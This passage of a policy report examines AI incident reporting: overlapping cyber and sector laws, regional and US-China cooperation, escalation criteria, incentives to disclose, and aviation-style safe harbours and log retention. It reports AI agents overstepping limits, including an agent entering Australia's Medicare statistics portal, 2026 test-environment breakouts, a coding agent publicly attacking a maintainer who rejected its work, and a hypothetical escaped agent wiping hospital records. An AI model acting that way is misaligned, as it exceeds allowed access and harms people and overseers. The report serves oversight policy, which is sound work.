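A reporting duty can take years to start. The American law of 2022 had produced no compulsory reports more than three years after it passed. Congress told CISA to write the detailed rules, and the agency published a draft in April 2024 that would have covered more than 300,000 organisations. Businesses and some members of Congress objected that the draft was too broad and overlapped with other requirements. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline and moved its target to May 2026, saying it wanted to reduce the burden and align the rule with those of other agencies.

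The law also covers hacking better than AI malfunctions, because it defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority". It would probably cover an AI agent breaking into a water company's network, but probably not a bad forecast from a model the company had installed itself.

NIS2 is broader, covering events that compromise data or services whatever the cause, so a faulty model that cut off a town's electricity could qualify. National authorities send anonymised summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months. But NIS2 depends on national laws, and in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for passing them, the European Commission was still pursuing 19 governments that hadn't fully done so. The directive doesn't require a report to name an AI model either.

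AI regulators could borrow one idea from the American law, which requires a federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to send it to CISA within 24 hours. Companies can also avoid reporting twice if another agency already collects substantially similar information and has an agreement with CISA.

### Knowledge of the harm or knowledge of the model

A medicines regulator knows whether ten times the usual dose of a drug is fatal or merely unpleasant, and it can order the product off the market. A new AI authority would have to hire people with that knowledge or ask the medicines regulator. Gailmard and colleagues therefore recommend extending existing systems where possible and flagging any report that concerns another agency. A central AI office or a joint team could coordinate the work. An office the size of the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main centre of expertise on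 AI models, could not investigate every crash and misdiagnosis. Gailmard and colleagues note that its budget was just $10 million in 2024.

One advantage of a single authority is that all reports would use the same definition and form. In CSET's 2024 paper on hybrid incident reporting, Dixon and Frase found that even the two main volunteer databases of AI incidents classify harms so differently that researchers struggle to compare them. They attribute similar gaps in American health care to the lack of a common framework. They also propose an independent board to investigate the most significant AI incidents, which could work with either arrangement.

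Some failures have no obvious sector regulator. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, did not involve a bank, a medical device or a vehicle. Without a central authority, nobody would be clearly responsible for receiving reports of similar incidents.

How much a central authority would add depends on where faults come from. Self-driving companies mostly run their own specialised software, so NHTSA can see most of what matters alone. If a hospital has configured its software badly, the medical regulator is also the right body to handle it. A central authority would add most when thousands of firms rent the same few general-purpose models, because one bad update can affect all of them.

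### One fault in three industries

Suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model used in an EU country. The new version sometimes ignores decimal commas, so it reads 2,5 as 25.

On Tuesday a bank's AI assistant misreads the debts in 400 loan applications, and the bank wrongly turns them down. On Thursday a hospital's prescribing software lists ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient ends up in intensive care. On Saturday a power company's planning tool overstates the spare capacity of a substation. Operators overload it, and 60,000 homes lose electricity for three hours.

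In the table, Monday is day 1, and each company is assumed to discover its problem on the day it happens and to take all the time the law allows. The prescribing software is a registered medical device with a ten-day reporting deadline, and the power cut is serious enough that it must be reported under NIS2. The bank's error is probably too small to count as a major incident under DORA. Under the second and third arrangements, companies use a common form with a field for the name and version of any AI model.

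| | Separate reporting | One shared entry point | A central body receives copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, day 2 | No report | No report | No report at first. The financial regulator can ask the bank once it hears of the pattern |
| Hospital, day 4 | The device authority learns of a dosing error by day 14 | The same, but the report names the model | The central body has a copy by day 15 |
| Power company, day 6 | The cybersecurity authority learns of a planning error by day 7 | The same, but the report names the model | The central body has a copy by day 8 |
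| Who can connect the cases | Probably only the developer, if customers complain | Any official who can search all the reports, from day 14 | Staff with the job of looking for patterns, from day 15 |

Under separate reporting, the device authority would probably order a correction to the prescribing software, and the cybersecurity authority would ask the power company to check its planning tool. Both responses would be reasonable, but other hospitals and power companies would keep using the same model. The developer might notice the pattern first, and could then have to tell the EU's AI Office under the developer's separate duty to report serious incidents.

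A shared entry point would mainly save companies from having to work out where to send a report. It would not ensure that anyone compares a hospital's report with a power company's. The European Commission's proposed single entry point, which leaves out AI Act reports, would be of limited use for finding a faulty model.

The central body would get the information a day later than officials using the shared entry point, but someone there would be responsible for comparing the cases. On day 15 its staff could ask the developer about the update and warn other regulators. The financial regulator could then find the 400 rejected loans, which no company had been required to report.

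Most of the delay comes from the ten-day medical deadline, and changing who receives the report would not shorten it. If every company had to send a short notice naming the product, the model and the apparent fault within 72 hours, the hospital's notice would arrive by day 7. The central body could connect the two cases on day 8, a week earlier.

The hospital can only name the model if it knows which one it is using. Software suppliers would therefore have to tell their customers which model and version a product contains, and when either changes. The description of the fault also matters, because a popular model will appear in many unrelated reports. Two incidents involving the same model in a week may be a coincidence, but they are probably related if the model lost a decimal comma in both.

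### What duplicate reports cost

NHTSA estimates that a simple report under the American crash order takes two hours of work by an engineer, two managers and a lawyer, and costs a company about $253. If the three firms in the example each sent the same form to three authorities instead of one, the six extra copies would cost about $1,500 at that rate, which is trivial compared with the harm.

Reports on AI failures will often be more complicated than reports on crashes. Copying a form costs little, but the expense grows when each authority has its own definition and deadline, because lawyers must then work out separately whether each duty applies. The engineers who must answer the questions are often the ones trying to fix the fault. The United States already has at least 45 federal cyber-reporting requirements, so American companies have good reason to complain about overlapping duties.

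Duplicate reports also waste regulators' time. NHTSA found that second reports of the same crash added little to its investigations and sometimes made it unclear whether there had been one crash or two. IIHS complains that duplicate records with conflicting details prevent users from getting usable results straight from the downloaded data.

Sending copies of a report between authorities would be better than asking the company to file again, but the law has to allow it. NHTSA can't give confidential business information from crash reports even to state governments, and financial regulators have their own secrecy rules. A law creating a central AI body would need to let regulators pass on the model's name and version, the date and a description of the fault. Regulators could first remove the names of patients and customers, since the central body would rarely need them to recognise a faulty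 model.

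## What can countries do together without a common regulator?

Countries without a common regulator can still share testing staff, an incident report form and a channel for urgent warnings. But a government can't warn its neighbours about an incident that no company has told it about, so these arrangements depend on national reporting laws.

### What four regional groups have agreed

| Region | Main arrangement | What is binding | Who runs it | Does it receive incident reports? |
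|---|---|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | ASEAN's guide to AI governance (2024) and its AI Safety Network (2025) | Nothing | Senior officials from member states, with a secretariat planned for Kuala Lumpur | Not among its listed functions |
| Africa | The African Union's continental AI strategy (2024) | Nothing specific to AI | The African Union's Commission and national governments | No |
| Latin America | Ministers' declarations at Santiago (2023) and Montevideo (2024) | Nothing | National ministries, with help from UNESCO and the development bank CAF | No |
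| Council of Europe | AI convention, open for signature since 2024 | The convention, for countries that ratify it, once it is in force | The Council's secretariat and a conference of member governments | No |

ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, has the most developed plans of the three groups outside Europe. Its guide gives companies voluntary advice on using AI responsibly. In October 2025, a declaration by ASEAN (2025) added a network for cooperation on AI safety. The region's digital ministers have since endorsed the network and chosen Kuala Lumpur for its secretariat, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The US-ASEAN Business Council describes the network as having a governing council of senior officials.

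CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists pooling expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice among the network's jobs. A secretariat with these jobs could help a government draft a reporting law, but a company whose AI agent had just broken into a bank's systems would have no reason to report the incident to it.

The African Union's strategy encourages governments to write their own AI policies. The Union also has a binding treaty, the Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity and personal data. It might apply if an AI agent exposed patients' records, but probably not if the agent gave a doctor bad advice. In Latin America, too, the binding rules are national, such as Peru's 2023 AI law.

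The Council of Europe's convention is the only one of these texts written as binding law on AI. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). But the convention enters into force only after five signatories, including three members of the Council, ratify it and at least three more months pass, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

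By late October 2026, only the EU had ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least four more ratifications are needed. Even if all four came in December, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

The convention would add little to incident reporting. Governments that join must report to each other on how they are carrying it out, but it has no procedure for reporting individual incidents. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which already has reporting duties.

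### How small countries share aviation inspectors

The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires every country to oversee the safety of its own airlines, even if it has only a few aircraft. Specialist inspectors are expensive, so groups of countries share them through regional safety oversight organisations. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office in Vanuatu, for example, sends inspectors to island states that could not keep a full team busy.

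Members delegate different amounts of work. Some organisations only train staff and draft common rules. Others also carry out inspections, but the national authority signs the certificate. The most powerful issue certificates themselves, as the EU's aviation agency does for aircraft designs. Members' contributions, fees and development donors fund the organisations. A country remains responsible under the Chicago Convention for the safety of its airlines, whatever it delegates.

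When countries share an authority, its failures affect all of them. In 2020 the US aviation regulator downgraded a group of Eastern Caribbean states together after finding that their joint authority did not meet international standards. Under the lower rating, a country's airlines can't start new services to the United States.

Reviews of these organisations have repeatedly found two weaknesses. Many organisations lack steady funding because members pay late or a donor's project ends. The Pacific office relied heavily on charging members for each job, so its income fell when they ordered fewer inspections. Many members have also kept the important legal powers for themselves. A regional inspector who finds a fault then has to persuade a national official to act on it, and the two may duplicate each other's work.

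A pooled AI office could test models and analyse incident reports for all its members, while each national government kept the power to fine a company or stop a sale. The members should pay a fixed annual contribution instead of a fee per test, because a government short of money will otherwise order fewer tests. They should also give the office the power, from the start, to receive companies' reports directly and to demand the records behind them.

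Joint oversight need not be prohibitively expensive. The main US centre for AI standards has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ten countries could match the US budget by contributing an average of $1 million each. That would probably pay for reading reports and investigating a few serious cases, but not for testing every frontier model thoroughly.

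Access would be a bigger problem than money. An AI office would usually need a foreign company's cooperation to examine a model, whereas an aviation inspector can visit an aircraft in its hangar. Uppsala University (2026) describes how a country like Sweden depends for access to the strongest cyber models on a private company and a foreign government that can revoke it.

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A regional office could not have overruled that order. But if a group of countries made access for testers a condition of selling a model, a developer would find it harder to refuse them than to refuse one country alone.

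### One form for many countries

Suppose an Indian company builds a medical assistant on an American model, and the assistant gives dangerous advice in a Kenyan clinic. The Kenyan authority may hear of the harm first. The Indian company knows how it configured the product, and the American developer knows what changed in the model. If each files a different form in its own country, officials may struggle to tell that the reports describe the same event.

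The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* is meant to prevent this. Its 29 criteria, in effect the fields of a report, cover the basic facts, the harm and who suffered it, the industry, and technical matters such as the data, the model and its task. The mandatory fields are basic ones, such as a description of what happened, and many technical fields are optional.

"Mandatory" here means only that a report is incomplete without the field. Nobody has to file a report unless a national law requires it, and the OECD lets countries tailor their responses to their own laws. A government could therefore make more fields compulsory, and the model's name and version would be a good choice.

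Many technical fields are optional, so the Kenyan clinic could report on the day of the accident and leave those details to the developer. Even with a shared form and the OECD's definition of an incident, officials would have to decide which reports to send abroad.

### When should a report cross a border?

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose that an official make that decision by checking eight criteria in order. They narrowed these down from 27 possible factors, which they collected from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. The official can escalate the incident if countries need to coordinate a response, send an alert if others would benefit from the information, or discard it.

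An official escalates at once if an incident meets the third criterion. Otherwise, the official escalates only if the harm reaches at least Level 4 on a five-level scale and spreads across borders. The table applies the criteria to the OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The right-hand column is an interpretation based on public accounts.

| Criterion | What the official checks | The Medicare breach |
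|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Whether AI was a cause, and how certain that is | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Whether existing law excludes the event, as it may for military AI | Probably not, but a country that exempts testing could stop here |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole model weights, or the developer lost control | Depends on the meaning of "lost control" |
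| 4. Pattern | Whether recent incidents share the same root cause | Possibly, with the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 5. Harm | Whether a recognised harm has reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) | Not by itself. The agent read non-public files, but an Australian review found that it accessed no sensitive personal data |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Whether containing the incident requires several countries | Probably not, if OpenAI could stop the agent itself |
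| 7. Irreversible harm | Whether permanent damage in one country affects others | No sign of it |
| 8. Near miss | Whether a narrowly avoided incident exposed a weakness that threatens others | Probably, because similar agents could enter other governments' websites |

The result depends on the third criterion. Australia's case goes straight to escalation if an agent that leaves its test environment counts as a loss of control, but it is only an alert if the term is limited to models that their developers can't stop. Gomez and colleagues seem to favour the narrower reading, since they rated it only an alert when a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. An alert also seems right for the Medicare breach, because other governments needed to check their own websites but did not need to run a joint response.

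The criteria would not have sped up the warning, because OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach. Gomez and colleagues make a related argument that reporting should be compulsory because developers can see most hazards first but have the least incentive to disclose them.

Their third criterion does improve on most current laws because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. Waiting to count victims before reporting would defeat the purpose, both for smallpox and for a model that has helped someone make a nerve agent. In the nerve agent case, the developer may never learn what the person did next.

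Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation and two to alerts, and they discarded three. They discarded one of the three, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. That looks like a design mistake, because a provisional alert would do very little harm if AI turned out to be irrelevant.

The severity scale also gave confusing results. Users of the Grok chatbot were making sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. The paper records this as an escalation because the images together passed the severity threshold, but it reports that the case did not reach Level 4 in any single category of harm. Governments would have to agree how to add up different harms before two officials could expect to classify such a case the same way. The team that wrote the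 criteria classified all the cases, and there were only ten, so the results can't show how often officials would disagree.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These users live in many countries, so the test for cross-border spread would always be met and would be useless as an alarm. The paper proposes reporting abnormal rises above the usual rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This is sensible, but it requires developers to measure the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories, and neither publishes a continuous count.

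### What the United States and China have put in writing

The two countries with the leading AI developers agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Few details are in writing, and officials have since described further plans.

| Subject | In writing | Described by officials |
|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Both governments announced an agreement to establish it | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents |
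| US–China dialogue | Both governments announced talks on risks and benefits, with the next round in or by November | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release |
| Human control of military AI | Nothing from the 2026 talks | Bessent reported an agreement that no major military operation should start without human involvement |
| Manchester Compact | Britain's own outline, with no agreed text | Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign it in November 2027 |

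The U.S. and Chinese statements from September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the U.S. statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". According to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Neither government seems to have published those details since.

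Bessent gave his fuller description in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He described the military understanding ten days later, after Trump and President Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen. No written statement from the talks mentioned the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

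In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported. Neither understanding is a treaty, but if a later government disputes what the leaders agreed in 2024, there are at least written accounts to cite.

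In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo said both countries would first need domestic laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. China already has a national reporting duty, but Congress hasn't passed one. Without it, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the US government might hear about it from China before it heard from the company.

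Experts also disagree about the threshold for a warning. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a computer system in either country could trigger one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Triolo's version would give more useful warnings, but a government might hesitate to admit to a rival that an agent from one of its companies had entered the rival's systems.

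The channel also faces political limits. Trump said in September that he did not want to open up American AI to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two countries could still exchange incident warnings, which can be as brief as the first river warnings. A more practical concern is whether anyone will be there to respond. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, leaders create "a channel rather than a process" if they lack agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

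### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its year leading the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a compact on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
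- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The British government has not yet said how soon a "quick" report would be due, who would receive it or what would happen to a developer that did not report. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. The institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, though good practice could later inform formal standards. Britain itself has no law requiring frontier developers to report incidents, which weakens its case for asking other countries to adopt one.

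Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact would also need the support of both the United States and China. Trump has dismissed international guardrails, posting in September that AI needs only a strong and smart president. A text that he and Xi could both sign might contain little more than the general principle of human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham has acknowledged the world can't wait until the summit in November 2027.

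Britain has therefore also talked of a regulatory "coalition of the willing", as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports. Many governments seem willing. In September, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and Kenya, called for compulsory testing and shared reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to consider a new institution to set standards. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not join the call, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the statement is not binding.

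OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for something similar at a UN Security Council meeting that month, saying the world needed fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the same meeting for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

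A coalition could start this without the United States or China. Its members could adopt the OECD's form, agree on when to send an alert, and name an official in each country to answer it. They could then pass national laws requiring any company that sells a frontier model in their markets to report serious incidents, as the EU already does.

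## What makes developers report candidly, and how are lessons shared?

A developer that reports an incident helps others avoid the same failure, but it may face lawsuits, penalties and bad press. Aviation has gone furthest in changing these incentives, by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes. To report candidly, AI developers would probably need similar protection and a greater chance of getting caught if they stay silent.

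### Why silence can be cheaper

In this invented example, a developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's server. If the developer reports the break-in, it loses 10 units, 6 from legal risk and 4 from staff time and bad publicity. If it hides the break-in, it has a 5% chance of being caught and losing 100 units. Its average loss from hiding the break-in is therefore 5 units, half the loss from reporting it.

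| Change | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5% of 100 = 5 | Hide |
| A safe harbour removes the legal risk | 4 | 5% of 100 = 5 | Report |
| The chance of getting caught rises to 15% | 10 | 15% of 100 = 15 | Report |
| A higher penalty raises the cost of getting caught to 300 | 10 | 5% of 300 = 15 | Report |
| A safe harbour removes half the legal risk, and the chance of getting caught rises to 8% | 7 | 8% of 100 = 8 | Report |

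If a report would save three other developers 20 units each, they gain 60 in total, but the developer that files it gets none of that. Kolt and colleagues proposed combining three remedies: safe harbours, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors who could help detect it.

A safe harbour can't prevent embarrassing headlines. If legal risk made up only 3 of the 10 units of harm from reporting, removing it would leave 7, and reporting would still harm the company more than hiding the break-in. Higher penalties may lead a company that fears ruin to try harder to destroy the evidence.

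Better detection looks the most dependable of the three. AI companies disclosed some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Whistleblower protections, such as those in California's SB 53, also make secrets harder to keep.

Companies don't make these calculations so neatly, and many managers would report a dangerous failure even if it harmed their own interests. But the worry about punishment is serious. Timothy Laseter, a professor at the University of Virginia's business school, thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they expect a report to trigger automatic penalties or shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*).

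### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions. The table applies them to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system and to California's law for frontier developers.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's aviation system | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both: fines for not reporting, and an annual summary of incidents |
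| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or others, to a government or private body | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to the state's emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly death or injury |
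| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then NASA removes the name | The office knows the developer but keeps the report confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Official review and possible sharing within government |

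One study examined nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reports usually go to regulators, while voluntary systems for learning tend to be run by agencies that can't punish anyone, which people trust more. Regulators may also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own work look bad.

Mandatory reporting mostly covers serious harm, and it can bring in a lot of information. One analysis estimated that 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database are ones that manufacturers were required to file. But companies exploit vague rules. When the US road-safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents it wanted, carmakers denied that defects existed or gave confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified.

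Anonymity mainly helps individuals who fear retaliation. In most mandatory systems, the authority knows which company has reported, though some systems keep the name confidential. The authority needs the name to ask the company questions and check whether it has fixed the fault.

Near misses are the hardest events to classify as mandatory or voluntary to report. By one estimate, they happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events, and researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own. Most near-miss reporting systems are voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar proposal for AI, which would require reports of deaths and other grave events but keep near-miss reports voluntary.

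### How NASA protects pilots who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA, which had no such power. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can all use it. A report goes through four steps:

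1. The reporter describes the event on a form that has a separate section for a name and contact details.
2. NASA's analysts look for urgent hazards and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. They send the section with the name back to the reporter, stamped with the date, and keep no copy. The reporter can use it later as proof of having filed.
4. They remove other identifying details and can add the report to a public database.

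The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

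The system has received more than 2 million reports, or over 40,000 a year on average, according to Wei and Heim. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Collecting information from several groups helps fill gaps. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%, according to the longer version of Wei and Heim's paper.

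A reporting system for American railways copied ASRS, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A neutral recipient is therefore not enough to make a voluntary system work.

Incident reporting in AI might follow the same path as on the railways. Wei and Heim point out that competition discourages AI developers from sharing, and that some of the FAA's programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Anonymity would also be much weaker. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier labs. Even if an alert omitted the company's name, readers could often guess it easily.

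A version of ASRS could still work for individual engineers. Large developers have enough staff to make an engineer who reports somewhat harder to identify, and a neutral body could learn of a disabled monitor or an ignored warning long before the company filed a report. Protection for the companies themselves would have to come from the law.

### Europe's mandatory and voluntary channels

The EU's aviation rules, in Regulation 376/2014, rely much less on a neutral recipient. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and other listed workers must report events that may pose a significant safety risk, including many near misses. They have 72 hours to report, normally to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. A separate voluntary channel takes reports of other hazards, including from people with no duty to report.

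The employer must analyse the event. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it sends the authority preliminary results within 30 days and final results, normally within three months. It must also monitor its corrective measures. National authorities put the reports, without personal details, into a shared European database.

Employers must not punish staff over a report, and authorities should not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches they learned of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Each country must also name a body where workers can report retaliation by their employer.

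The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary channels for reporting near misses, but European aviation suggests that lawmakers can make these reports compulsory and still protect the people who file them. An AI law would have to adapt those protections because they were designed mainly for workers, while AI developers are companies with legal and financial interests.

### Does reporting prevent accidents?

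Aviation owes much of its safety record to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. That is plausible but hard to measure, because airliners have also gained more reliable engines, better simulators and automatic collision warnings since the 1970s. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also covers the whole United States, so researchers have no similar group of American pilots without it for comparison.

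Researchers have better evidence that reporting uncovers hazards. Wei and Heim cite findings that the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) produced information that no other source had. But its reports can't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and people who could lose a licence have more reason to file.

The strongest quantitative evidence cited comes from cybersecurity, where laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. But attorneys general can sue, so companies may have protected data better to avoid lawsuits. The result is therefore stronger evidence for mandatory reporting than for a confidential reporting system like NASA's.

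This evidence is enough to justify a short report, which takes little effort, but it is weaker support for an elaborate system. Wei and Heim did not attempt a full comparison of costs and benefits.

### GovAI's seven proposals

In September 2026 GovAI made seven recommendations for reporting on frontier AI. None has a long track record in AI, so lawmakers should treat them as proposals to test. Suggested ways to test them are in the right-hand column.

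| GovAI's recommendation | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Do the reports reveal faults before they cause harm, and can officials keep up with them? |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Do developers keep running demanding tests once the results may be reportable? |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Do investigators find causes that the developer's own report missed? |
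| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | How long does it take to trace an agent in an unannounced exercise? |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | Can an outsider reconstruct an event from a year ago? |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Of the incidents that outsiders discover, how many had the developer already reported? |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Does the same fault recur, at that developer or another? |

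A rise in reports could mean that companies have become more candid or that their agents are misbehaving more often. The test for safe harbours therefore uses incidents that outsiders discover as a separate check on candour, although these incidents won't be a representative sample.

### Who should investigate?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines or fine anyone. It can demand evidence, and it lets the manufacturer and the airline contribute engineers under its direction. Taking part gives companies access to information about the incident, which gives them a reason to cooperate. The board then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. The transportation department must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, but can refuse them. People suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence.

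AI has no equivalent. GovAI says voluntary investigations, such as those into the Hugging Face intrusion, produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. At a panel on the breakouts, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said voluntary reports were insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents.

The NTSB uses manufacturers' engineers to help investigate jet engine failures because they know the engines best, but it keeps control of the inquiry. An AI board could do the same with developers. This would address the best objection to independent investigation, that only the developer understands its model well enough to explain the failure. The board would need the power to demand records and the staff to rerun an incident, and it should be able to publish without the developer's permission.

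Unlike air crash investigators, AI investigators could rerun the incident. A developer can put the same model into a copy of the same environment hundreds of times and see how often it escapes, but only if the company has kept the model version, the settings and the logs.

### Keeping the evidence

An agent may read a web page on Monday, save a note to its memory and act on that note on Friday. An investigator with only Friday's log would struggle to explain what happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, therefore recommends recording the agent's whole path, including its messages, tool use, memory changes and any work it passed to other agents. The paper is about agents that attackers have compromised, but similar records would help explain misbehaviour by an agent that no one had attacked.

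The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to catch a compromise that builds up slowly. The Act also doesn't specify any log fields for tool use, memory or delegation. A developer that searches its old tests for incidents, as Anthropic did in 2026, can find only those that appear in the records it has kept.

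Two years would be a more sensible minimum for keeping logs from frontier agents that can reach outside systems. Storage would cost money, and the logs could contain customers' private data or passwords that attackers would want to steal. A developer could reduce that risk by encrypting old logs and deleting personal details that investigators are unlikely to need. When an incident is discovered, the developer should have to freeze the relevant records, whatever their age.

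Wei and Heim note that firms sometimes keep less documentation because they fear it will be used against them in court. A duty to report incidents without a duty to preserve logs could therefore leave investigators with very little to check the reports against.

### What should a safe harbour cover?

Fear of liability is among the most common reasons people give for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. People don't always act as they say they will in surveys, but it is plausible that this protection would increase reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a much bigger incentive than keeping reports out of court, which is immunity from liability in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure.

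Immunity that broad could shield negligence. Suppose an engineer warns that a test environment is connected to the internet, a manager ignores the warning, and an AI agent escapes and wipes a hospital's records. If filing a report made the developer immune from liability, the hospital would bear the losses from the manager's decision. Developers would also have less reason to secure future test environments. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as a backstop for a developer's other duties.

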